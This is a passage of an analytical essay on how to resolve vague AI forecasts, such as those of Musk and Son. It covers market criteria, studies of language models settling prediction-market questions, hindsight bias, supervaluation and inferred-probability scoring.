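| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Developers have little reason to try |

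The list looks precise, and in 2020 it was a reasonable attempt to require a range of abilities. Its weaknesses are more in the conditions attached to the scores than in the scores themselves. The limit on SAT exams was meant to exclude memorisation, but companies now train models on enormous amounts of web text without publishing the training data, so no resolver could confirm that a model had been trained on only nine exams.

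Opinions about which test is hardest have also changed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued for the conversation test, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. By early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was saying that only the Atari game remained. According to his list, as reported in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), GPT-4.5 passed the conversation test, GPT-3 passed the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 passed the SAT. One objection is that these are three models rather than one unified system. This objection is fairly weak in substance, since a newer model would presumably pass the tests its predecessors passed, but a resolver who follows the text still needs someone to demonstrate it.

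Metaculus's forecasters have moved their median date further away as AI has improved. The median stood at 18 October 2025 when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, at 2 May 2027 in July 2025, and at 23 June 2028 in June 2026, when the Metaculus question was still open (Metaculus). In the roughly 11 months between the last two readings, the date moved nearly 14 months later. The forecast may now depend more on when somebody will run the Atari test properly than on how general AI has become. Administrators can hardly rewrite the criteria, because Metaculus avoids changes of meaning that would hurt people who have already forecast, and about 1,700 people had done so by June 2026.

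The Manifold market on the same idea used a looser criterion. It would settle on Yes if the milestone had been reached and "industry experts" agreed. One trader declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased. Another bet on No because of the Atari game and the word "unified", although the market's text mentions neither. A looser criterion avoids relying on obsolete tests, but traders may interpret it differently.

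A market can also lose the person responsible for settling it. The writer of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and the traders then had to discuss whether to borrow the criteria of another market, which requires a demanding Turing test. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* handles the risk of missing evidence better. If nobody runs the comparison, the market settles at the writer's estimate of the probability that an AI of the time could have won, given four months of one engineer's work. The writer promised not to trade in the market.

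### Bets that need an arbiter

A private bet has no platform to settle it. Kurzweil's wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, is not yet due. A bet about cultured meat shows what can go wrong at settlement. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether restaurants would sell meat grown from cells at a menu price under $100. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that by late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant, or even "restaurant". Both bettors had presumably thought the meaning of "restaurant" was clear in 2016. They chose an arbiter, who had to make the terms more precise before applying them.

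Forecasters can reduce the problem by naming the judge in the forecast. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the author checks their own predictions about AI. One required a model to write a text adventure "that I consider to be as good as" a particular admired game. This criterion is subjective, but it specifies who decides. The author judged that it had not been met and mentioned that two AI models, Sol and Fable, agreed. Another prediction, that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, required no subjective judgment because several systems got perfect scores.

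### Language models as resolvers

Asking a language model for a verdict is cheap, and the model has no financial stake in the outcome. Researchers have measured how often models' verdicts match people's in three different settings.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and then settle them. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately for each answer. When they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. A human expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions, spending 13 minutes on each, and found four errors.

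Two of the four were questions that the system should have annulled. The expert would have annulled three of the 100, and the system annulled only one of those. Across the full set, it annulled five questions, while the expert's rate would suggest about 45. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. Bosse and colleagues say that these agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The questions had also passed a filter for clear wording, so failure to annul would probably cause more errors on vaguer ones. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

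Kota gave 1,189 settled Kalshi questions to three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. All three saw the same web sources for each question, ten at most. A majority vote of the models matched Kalshi's verdict 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model and 59% for answering No to everything. The vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases.

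The models wrongly answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level. They had received only forecasts written before the period began, so they found no report that it had. Another question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. Under the criteria, this meant as a word in the lyrics, but one model took Star to be a performer.

The three models were more accurate when they agreed. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, they were right only 58% of the time. A platform could let models settle the questions they confidently agree on and send the rest to people.

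In a second arrangement, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers, and accuracy was only 76%, a drop of seven percentage points. Nearly all of that gap must have existed before the debate started, because the models changed 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, for a net loss of two out of 3,567. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that the drop came from debate, in which a confident but mistaken model talks a correct one out of its answer.

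Wen and colleagues asked five models with web access to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, three times each. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, and one version of GPT-4o in 71.4%. These figures probably overstate the models' ability. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each question was settled, but the outcomes were already online. Many of the disputes may also have been simple cases of somebody proposing an outcome too early. The typical question in the data drew one objection and then an accepted second proposal, and under Polymarket's rules such a question never reaches a vote.

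If UMA's token holders got a question wrong, using their vote as the answer key gives a model credit for repeating the mistake. In the dispute over whether Zelensky's jacket was a suit, a model's agreement with the vote measures how well it predicts the voters.

The same researchers asked models to predict, from the rules alone, which markets would end in dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, and little from the wording. The models may also just have been bad at spotting the word that would cause trouble. All the models in the three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would surely search better, but that wouldn't settle what "suit" means.

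### Rules for a forecast that never had any

Metaculus would not have accepted "AI will be 10,000 times smarter than humans" as a question. It does keep pages of predictions by public figures, and links each one to precise questions that are relevant to the claim but don't have to match it. Masayoshi Son's forecast could have such a page today, with separate questions on, say, task length and expert-level exams. The answers would be evidence for or against his forecast.

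Anyone who wants a verdict in 2035 can set the procedure now, even if nobody can agree on the criteria. The first step is to choose a resolver, who shouldn't own SoftBank shares, work for an AI company or have already judged the forecast in public. That excludes many of the people who know most about it, so a small council with declared interests may be more realistic. The council needs named substitutes, because over nine years people may retire and accounts may disappear.

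The measures used to settle a question also need substitutes. METR may no longer publish time horizons in 2035, or its tasks may be outdated. Ranking the substitutes in advance, with a rule for when to move to the next one, leaves the people settling the question less room to pick the measure that gives the answer they want.

The council should also publish its reasons. A token vote produces only a tally, so readers can't tell whether No meant that the machines were no smarter than people or that they were smarter, but by a factor of less than 10,000. From written reasons, readers could learn which of the two the council had found and how it had interpreted the question.

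Finally, the council must be able to cancel a question, and Metaculus's two labels for this suit Son's forecast well. If the records needed to compare 2035 with 2024 are missing, the council should label the forecast Ambiguous. If the machines plainly outdo people but Son's wording gives no way to determine the multiple, the council should annul it. But Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in Yes or annulment, because they give forecasters bad incentives. Son's forecast, taken literally, has the opposite bias, because a ranking of machines and people could refute it but never confirm it.

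## Choosing a reading when the outcome is known

A council that judges Masayoshi Son's forecast in 2035 will have to choose how to read it, whatever rules the council has about who decides and when to cancel. Its members will know the outcome by then, and psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgment.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on a war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of them then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others made the same estimates after reading a version with one more sentence, which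 presented one of the four as what had really happened. These are the averages for one set of 100 students in Jerusalem:

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

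Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students rated the outcome they had read about as more likely, whether or not it had really happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a scale of one to seven. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one group, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. This result is probably the most important one for a resolver, because deciding which facts about an AI system bear on the word "smarter" is a similar judgment, and the facts that fit the known outcome are likely to seem the most relevant.

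Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the estimates of other students who hadn't seen an ending, it was 8.7. That guessing task is much the same as a resolver's when asking what a listener in 2024 would have understood. Forecasters also misremember their own estimates. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague had people estimate the chances of various results. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher chances than they had to the results they believed had happened.

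Attempts to repeat the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists another failed attempt. Earlier, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias seems to be real but smaller than the Gurkha table suggests.

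None of these experiments asked people to choose a meaning for a vague sentence, so applying their results to forecasts is an inference. If it holds, telling resolvers to be careful won't do much. According to the review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it.

### Enough readings for any verdict

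Even a resolver with no hindsight bias would have too much freedom in choosing a reading. Take the forecast that AI will be smarter than any single human next year. "Smarter" could refer to knowledge, puzzle scores or the length of the jobs that AI can finish. The human could be a typical one or the best alive. The deadline could be 31 December or a few months later, and the AI could be a released product or a model that exists only in a laboratory. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 readings. If each independently had a 10% chance of being true, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was true (1 − 0.9²⁴). The readings overlap a lot, so the actual figure is lower, but an admirer of the forecaster who can search all 24 has a good chance of finding one that makes the forecast true.

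Critics can also choose the reading that suits them. They can take "smarter than any single human" to mean better at everything, and a machine will nearly always do something badly. By that standard no person is smarter than any other, since even a great physicist is presumably worse than her neighbour at something.

### Fixing the readings before the values

A resolver can give up most of this freedom by making the choices in writing and in a fixed order:

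1. Find the original words, their date and what prompted them, along with anything the forecaster said about their meaning before the deadline.
2. List every reading that a reasonable listener could have accepted at the time.
3. For each reading, write down the yardstick, the threshold, the closing date and what happens if the data are missing. Do this before looking up any values.
4. Have someone else apply the checks, preferably two people who work separately and don't know which verdict the list's author expects.
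5. Publish all the verdicts, including every "cannot tell", and give reasons for each rejected reading.

News reports are a poor substitute for the original words. In April 2024, Windows Central reported that Elon Musk expected AI to surpass people by the end of 2026, but the same article quotes him as saying "around the end of next year", which means 2025. A resolver who relied on the summary would give Musk an extra year, during which AI improved a great deal.

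Listing the readings is the weakest part of the procedure, because whoever lists them usually knows roughly how things turned out. People who want opposite verdicts should therefore both contribute to the list, and each reading should be supported by something the forecaster or audience said at the time. An old language model could also suggest readings. Llama 2, a downloadable Meta model from 2023, has no information in its training data about what AI was like at the end of 2025. It is weak by today's standards, but suggesting what a sentence might mean is an easy task.

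Two tests rule out the worst readings. A reading is unacceptable if it was already true when the forecaster spoke, since people don't forecast what everyone can already see. It is also unacceptable if it requires more than the word ordinarily means, as when the critic reads "smarter" as "better at everything".

### True on every acceptable reading

The procedure usually leaves several readings, which may lead to different answers. Philosophers who study vagueness have a rule for this. Suppose a host promises dinner in the evening, and his guests disagree about whether evening starts at five, six or seven. Whichever guest is right, he keeps his promise if he serves dinner at nine and breaks it if he serves dinner at noon. If he serves dinner at half past five, whether he has kept his promise depends on when evening starts, which the word leaves open.

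*Supervaluation* counts a forecast as true if it is true on every acceptable reading, false if it is false on every acceptable reading, and undetermined otherwise. Bas van Fraassen devised the method in the 1960s for sentences about things that don't exist, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. The resolver can therefore reach a firm verdict without deciding what "smarter" means, as long as every acceptable reading gives the same result.

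The rule also requires the resolver to use a word in the same way throughout a forecast. If Musk predicts that AI will be smarter than any single human and, in a later year, smarter than all humans combined, a resolver who measures the first claim by knowledge has to measure the second by knowledge too, not by puzzle scores.

A serious weakness of supervaluation is that "acceptable" is vague too. One far-fetched reading on which the forecast is true is enough to change the verdict from "false" to "undetermined", so a forecaster's supporters have a reason to keep suggesting readings. The rule also favours vague forecasters, because the more readings a sentence allows, the harder it is for all of them to be false. It treats a forecast that is true on nine readings out of ten the same as one that is true on only one, so the resolver should publish the verdict on each reading as well as the overall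 verdict.

A resolver could instead read the forecast charitably. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can understand each other only if they assume the other person is mostly reasonable and right. This is good advice if the resolver asks what a sensible person could have believed when the forecast was made. But a resolver who applies it with the outcome in mind will look for a reading on which the forecast came true, and a forecast with enough possible readings can pass almost regardless of what happened.

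The speaker could also decide what the forecast meant. A definition they gave before the deadline should usually outweigh a listener's guess, unless it contradicts the words of the forecast. A definition given afterwards is worth very little because knowing the outcome can distort the speaker's memory of what they meant, as people's memories of their predictions about Nixon's travels suggest.

Forecasts also influence people who never hear the speaker's explanations. If investors act on a sentence, their reading of it matters even if the speaker meant something else. A resolver can get some idea of that reading from press reports of the time or from a survey conducted before the deadline. But ordinary listeners may have no definite reading. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, Son asked who knew what ASI was, and he estimated that about 5% of the audience raised their hands.

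Supervaluation is the best of these methods for reaching an overall verdict. The forecaster's early explanations and the listeners' understanding help determine which readings belong on the list. Charity is useful mainly for ruling out readings that would have been absurd when the forecaster spoke.

### Musk's forecast for 2025

In a post on X on 13 March 2024, Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" (quoted in Modern Ghana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’*). He added that by 2029 AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of predictions, Musk was sharing a podcast clip of Ray Kurzweil.

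A few weeks later, Musk said in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it would come "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying "probably around the end of next year". The interview confirms that Musk was comparing AI with the smartest person alive, not a typical one. It leaves some doubt about the deadline, since two years from the interview would be April 2026. But Musk wrote only "next year" in the March 2024 post, so the closing date is 31 December 2025.

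Only models that existed by the forecast's cut-off date count, though evidence about them can come later. A test run in January 2026 on a model from December 2025 is fair evidence, but a test of a model from April 2026 isn't, even if that model was already in development in 2025. The cut-off matters to anyone judging the forecast now. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a few teenagers solved all six. A year later, several AI systems got perfect scores.

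| Reading | Yardstick and threshold | Evidence for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons better than the smartest person | Puzzle tests: a score that nobody alive reaches | Best public score of 135, which about one person in 100 reaches | False |
| Is more capable overall than the smartest person | The ten-ability checklist: close to full marks | GPT-5 scored 57%, with nothing for storing new memories | False |
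| Can do longer mental work than a skilled person can | METR's time horizon: more than a working week (40 hours) | 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 | False |
| Beats the best specialist in every field | Any field where a person still wins | Some olympiad contestants beat the best AI in July | False |
| Knows more than any one person | Factual questions on all subjects | Almost certainly passed | True, but rejected as already true in March 2024 |

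The forecast is false on all four remaining readings, so it is false under supervaluation. The reading that requires AI to win in every field is too strict for the plain word "smarter", and a resolver could drop it without changing the result. Of the others, the time-horizon reading is the least secure. METR's interval for GPT-5.2 includes eight hours, so if the person had one working day instead of a week, nobody could tell whether the person or the model was ahead.

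The verdict depends most on rejecting the reading about knowledge, because accepting it would leave the forecast undetermined. A resolver has good reasons to reject it. Musk was predicting something that had yet to happen, but GPT-4 could already answer questions on more subjects than any person when he wrote his post. The idea that AI was ahead in some respects wasn't new either, since Son had said five months earlier that generative AI already exceeded human intelligence in certain areas (Reuters, 2023).

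The forecast would have failed even with a later deadline, at least on the puzzle tests. GPT-5.4 Pro's public score was 150 in 2026, and even if that score is taken at face value, about 3.5 million people could match it. An unreleased model could in theory change the verdict, but only if it was far ahead of anything on sale in December 2025.

Gary Marcus, the AI Forecast Ledger and the archive Boys Who Cried AI all mark Musk's forecast as wrong. The archive's reason is that no AI had surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That standard is stricter than Musk's wording, and the entry doesn't name a test. The verdict is still right, because the forecast also fails on more lenient readings.

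Musk's "probably" affects how much a miss should count against him, but not whether AI had become smarter than any single human by the deadline. His claim about 2029 is still open.

### What Son forecast in 2023 and 2024

Son's forecasts are harder because he made several, and journalists reported them differently. On 4 October 2023 he spoke at SoftBank World, a corporate conference in Tokyo. AP's *SoftBank’s Son says AI will surpass human intelligence in a decade* quotes him as saying that AGI would surpass "the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years". Reuters reported the same figures. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that AI will reach ten times the intelligence of all humanity by 2030, although it also reports that AGI will arrive in "less than 10 years". A longer extract from the Reuters report, posted on Slashdot,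 adds that ASI would take 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000.

Son's speech to shareholders on 21 June 2024 is easier to check because SoftBank Group published a Japanese transcript, *第44回定時株主総会* (2024). In the speech, Son expects AGI within three to five years and ASI in about ten. He says his public estimate of "within ten years" for AGI had been modest and that he really expected it sooner. In his English letter of the same day, he still puts AGI at "less than ten years".

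| Source | Stage | Multiple | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP and Reuters, October 2023 | AGI | 10 | All human intelligence added together | By 2033 |
| Fortune, October 2023 | AI | 10 | All of humanity | By 2030 |
| Slashdot, October 2023 | ASI | 10,000 | "Human intelligence" | 2043 |
| SoftBank Group, June 2024 | AGI | 1 to 10 | One person | 2027 to 2029 |
| AI News, June 2024 | AI | 1 to 10 | "Humans" | 2030 |
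| SoftBank Group, June 2024 | ASI | 10,000 | Any genius | About 2034 |
| AI News, June 2024 | ASI | 10,000 | "Human intelligence" | 2035 |

Some of the differences are only matters of reporting. The years 2030 and 2035 are close to what Son said in June 2024, and a resolver could accept either the spoken dates or the rounded ones. But Son did change what he compared AGI with. In the 2023 speech he put it at ten times the sum of human wisdom, and eight months later he put it at the level of one gifted person. The reporters hadn't misheard the 2023 speech, because a newsletter from a school in Kita City, Tokyo, summarises a video of it and gives the same comparison.

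Son's forecast for ASI also changed, from 20 years away in 2023 to about ten in 2024. The expected date became about nine years earlier in less than nine months. The multiple stayed at 10,000, but its meaning probably changed. If AGI in 2023 meant ten times the intelligence of all humanity, then ASI must have meant 10,000 times that of all humanity, because otherwise ASI, the higher stage, could have been less intelligent than AGI. In 2024 Son compared ASI with a single genius.

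A resolver should judge the 2023 and 2024 speeches as separate forecasts. Otherwise, a defender in 2034 could combine the easier multiple from one with the later date from the other.

The 2024 transcript also settles several points that the press accounts left open. Son says he doesn't mean the work of 10,000 people but something 10,000 times smarter than any genius, which rules out counting how many workers a system could replace. The baseline is still ambiguous, because in the same passage he calls ASI 10,000 times as smart as "human intelligence". If he means an ordinary person's intelligence, that bar is ten times lower by his own figures. The multiple applies to the whole network of AGIs, not to each model in it. He describes AGI as surpassing people in ways of thinking, wisdom and knowledge, so a resolver can leave physical skills out of the AGI forecast.

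Son says that within ten years AGI will overtake the wisdom of all humanity, a phrase that remains ambiguous even in the original Japanese. It could mean everyone's wisdom added together or each person's taken separately. The first reading would return to the much bolder claim of 2023, while the second fits better with an AGI at the level of a genius.

### Where the 10,000 came from

Son told the shareholders that there was no agreed multiple for ASI and that he had chosen 10,000 himself. He added that 100 would do, because a genius couldn't compete with something 100 times smarter either, though he pictured about 10,000. He thus nearly withdrew the number, leaving the claim that ASI will be hopelessly out of reach for the cleverest people. A resolver could judge that claim without a ratio scale, because it requires only an ordering and a wide gap.

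SoftBank's other definitions support this weaker reading. SoftBank News (2023) described ASI as AI that surpasses human abilities on every task and problem, without giving a multiple. In June 2025, Son defined it in SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* simply as AI that surpasses the human brain.

Son gave a different explanation in Seoul on 5 December 2025, when he told South Korea's president that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's was 10,000 times. He said that with ASI, "we will become fish" (AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, 2025). This was a year and a half after the forecast but long before its deadline. The comparison is older. According to the Kita City newsletter, Son opened the 2023 speech with a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it the letters "abc". He then said that the strength of an intelligence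 depends on learning and on hardware, meaning the number of neurons.

The 10,000 may be a ratio of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million, a plausible number for a small fish. A machine with the same advantage over people would need 860 trillion neurons. If each transistor counts as one neuron, as in Son's 2017 forecast, about 10,750 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 billion transistors each would be enough. Companies were already running larger clusters when Son spoke in June 2024, so this reading fails the test that the prediction must not already be true.

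The comparison makes more sense as a claim about understanding. A goldfish can't learn the alphabet however patiently someone teaches it. On this reading, human specialists couldn't learn to follow the best work of ASI. A resolver can check this, with some difficulty. It is a stronger claim than that no genius can compete, because people often lose to a chess engine and then understand why its moves were good.

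### Checks to write before the deadlines

Son's deadlines haven't passed, so resolvers can still write the checks without knowing the results. The number of fields and the length of study in this table are only suggestions, and the dates come from the 2024 transcript.

| Forecast and reading | Yardstick | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by mid-2029 equals an ordinary person | The ten-ability checklist | True if it gets close to full marks, with no ability near zero |
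| AGI by mid-2029 equals a genius | Contests with leading experts in 20 intellectual fields | True if it at least draws in nearly all of them |
| ASI by mid-2034 is beyond any genius | The same contests | True if the experts win nowhere, false if they still win in several fields |
| ASI by mid-2034 makes people like goldfish | Specialists spend a year studying its best work | True if most of them still can't follow it |
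| ASI by mid-2034 has 10,000 times a person's capacity | Task length, against one working year | Nothing at present, as nobody can time a job of 10,000 working years |

Son's AGI forecast is easy to satisfy because its range of 1 to 10 covers everything from an ordinary person to a genius. If the machines of 2029 match an educated adult but not the best experts, the forecast will be correct only at the bottom of its range. The resolver should mark it as true and record that the upper reading failed.

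The ASI forecast will be false on every reading if leading experts still beat AI in several fields in 2034. If experts no longer beat AI in any field, the readings will probably give different results. The forecast would be true on Son's own explanation, could be true or false on the goldfish reading, and might have no verdict on the reading based on task length. Supervaluation would then return "undetermined" despite an extraordinary advance in AI.

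Son's explanation could reasonably decide the reading, since he gave it in the same speech as the forecast, ten years before the deadline. But he gave it in Japanese to a room of shareholders. His English letter gives the figure of ten thousand but omits his concession that 100 would do, and reports such as Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) gave "a factor of 10,000". Investors abroad therefore had no reason to think the number was optional. It would be fairest to conclude both that AI had gone beyond any genius, as Son predicted, and that nobody could confirm the multiple he advertised.

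The deadline may also move. At the June 2026 shareholder meeting, Son still placed ASI in the next decade, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), a machine-written digest. Ten years from that meeting is 2036, two years later than the deadline in the 2024 speech. A resolver should record this as a new forecast and still judge the old one in 2034.

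## Scoring a forecast that was never precise

Anyone can be lucky once, so a resolver has to score many of a forecaster's predictions and average the scores to find out whether that forecaster deserves trust. The usual scores are calculated from the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Elon Musk's post that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 can't be scored this way, because it gives no numerical probability and doesn't define "smarter" well enough to record an outcome.

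### Readers infer the probability, raters judge the outcome

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, worked out how to get both numbers from documents whose authors never supplied them. Their method has four steps:

1. **Extract the events.** A researcher lists every event that the document forecasts, staying close to the original wording even if it is vague. Events that depend on an "if" stay off the list.
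2. **Infer the probabilities.** Several readers study the document and write down how likely it makes each event sound, leaving aside what they believe themselves. The average of their answers is the *inferred probability*.
3. **Judge what happened.** Raters who have never seen the document research each event and mark it true, false or unknown, with two options for "not sure, but I tend to think". Nothing on their list reveals whether the author expected the event to happen.
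4. **Score the forecasts** as if the author had stated the inferred probabilities.

A 2007 US intelligence report on Iraq, for example, said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two readers inferred probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 that this would hold, and a third declined to answer. One rater judged that it had not held, and the other couldn't tell. The researchers accepted one rater's verdict if the other didn't contradict it, so they scored a forecast of 0.83 against an outcome of 0, for an error of 0.83. The same report said Turkey was determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers inferred probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The raters contradicted each other, so the researchers didn't score the event.

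Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 14 documents and found 237 events. Nine documents came from the forecasting company Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were US National Intelligence Estimates. Three readers covered all the documents, and their agreement, measured by correlation, was 0.70 out of a possible 1. But one reader's average probability was 0.71 and another's was 0.62, so the choice of reader can make the same author seem noticeably bolder or more cautious. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

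The documents were well *calibrated*, meaning that events with a given inferred probability happened about that often. The inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with roughly 15 in Philip Tetlock's long-running studies of political experts who stated their probabilities as numbers. The average gap between inferred probability and outcome was 0.356, which looks poor, since anyone can get 0.5 by always saying 50%.

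The two results are consistent because authors skip the obvious and mostly describe things they think will happen. Someone who forecast only events with a 75% chance, and gave each one exactly that probability, would still have an average error of 0.375. A resolver should therefore not use average error to compare a forecaster who makes daring claims about AI with one who makes safe ones. Calibration is a fairer comparison, though it takes dozens of forecasts to measure.

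### What "likely" is worth as a number

Step two relies on people attaching similar numbers to the same words, and on average they do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews this research, including a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions that found that populations broadly agree on most words, with the notable exception of "possible". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies to give one figure for each phrase: 0.85 for "very likely", 0.72 for "quite likely", 0.59 for "somewhat likely" and 0.21 for "not likely".

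Individual answers vary widely around these averages. In one of the studies, the middle half of the answers for plain "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. A resolver therefore needs several readers. They should see the whole statement, because the surrounding sentences can show how sure the speaker was.

Language models would be an inexpensive way to translate words like "probably" into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites a finding that models do this much as people do, except that their prior beliefs about the statement distort the result. A model with information about how 2025 turned out might infer a lower number from Musk's "probably" than from the same word in a weather forecast.

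### Correcting for mistaken raters

Lehner and colleagues estimated how often their raters were right from how often they agreed. Suppose each rater is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.79

The solution is *a* = 0.88, so agreement of 79% implies raters who are 88% accurate.

Mistakes pull the observed share of true events towards one half. If 75% of the events really happened and the raters are 90% accurate, they will correctly mark 67.5% of the events as true and wrongly mark another 2.5% as true, for a total of 70%. A resolver can run the calculation backwards:

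true share = (observed share + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

If raters mark 70% of events as true and are 90% accurate, the corrected share is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. The correction made little difference to the 14 documents. Of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 0.9, raters marked 80% as true, and the corrected share was 84%. One reason for the small difference is that two raters who agree are much more reliable than one. If each is 88% accurate and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, a shared verdict is right 98% of the time.

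Raters may also be better at recognising successes than failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general correction that allows for this:

true share = (observed share + *F* − 1) / (*T* + *F* − 1)

*T* is the share of true forecasts that raters mark as true, and *F* is the share of false forecasts that they mark as true. With lenient raters (*T* = 90%, *F* = 70%), a forecaster who was right 40% of the time would appear to be right 78% of the time.

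To use this formula, a resolver must first estimate *T* and *F* by testing the raters on events with known answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating the true share to within a ten-point range takes about 200 such events. Weak raters make the estimate less precise because they bring the denominator close to zero. If they are right only 60% of the time, the formula multiplies any error in the observed share by five. Epidemiologists, who have used this correction for decades, warn against applying it indiscriminately, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats their warning.

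All these corrections assume that there is a fact for the raters to get wrong, which is reasonable for an event such as an election result. But Stratfor also forecast that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. Two raters who knew everything about the negotiations could still disagree about whether that happened, because they draw the line for "backing down" in different places. Their disagreement wouldn't mean that one of them had made a mistake. "Smarter than humans" is much more like the Iran forecast than like an election result.

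### Whether readers can ignore what they know

Eleven of the 14 documents were years old when the readers saw them, so hindsight could have influenced the probabilities they inferred. To check, Lehner and colleagues had readers work on three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year. The average error was 0.38 for the older Stratfor forecasts and 0.31 for the new ones, with similar calibration. If hindsight had made the older forecasts look more accurate, they should have had the lower error.

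This is weak evidence, because nobody read the same document both before and after the event. One of the three new forecasts, on Sudan, also contained 14 events that readers considered very unlikely (7.5% on average) and that didn't happen. Without that document, the new forecasts would have had an average error of about 0.40, slightly worse than the old ones. A better test would give the same document to two groups, one before the deadline and one after. Anyone planning to judge Masayoshi Son's 2034 forecast could collect the first group's answers now.

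Stastny and Lehner (2018) put the method to a harder test in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 questions from 41 reports by US intelligence analysts and put them to a play-money prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred probabilities for the same questions. The average error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the inferred probabilities. The gap was about the same for the 71 questions the researchers had made precise as for the 28 they had left vague.

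The market had newer information than the reports, but this seems to explain only a little of the gap. When the readers updated their inferred probabilities for recent events, the error fell only to 0.394.

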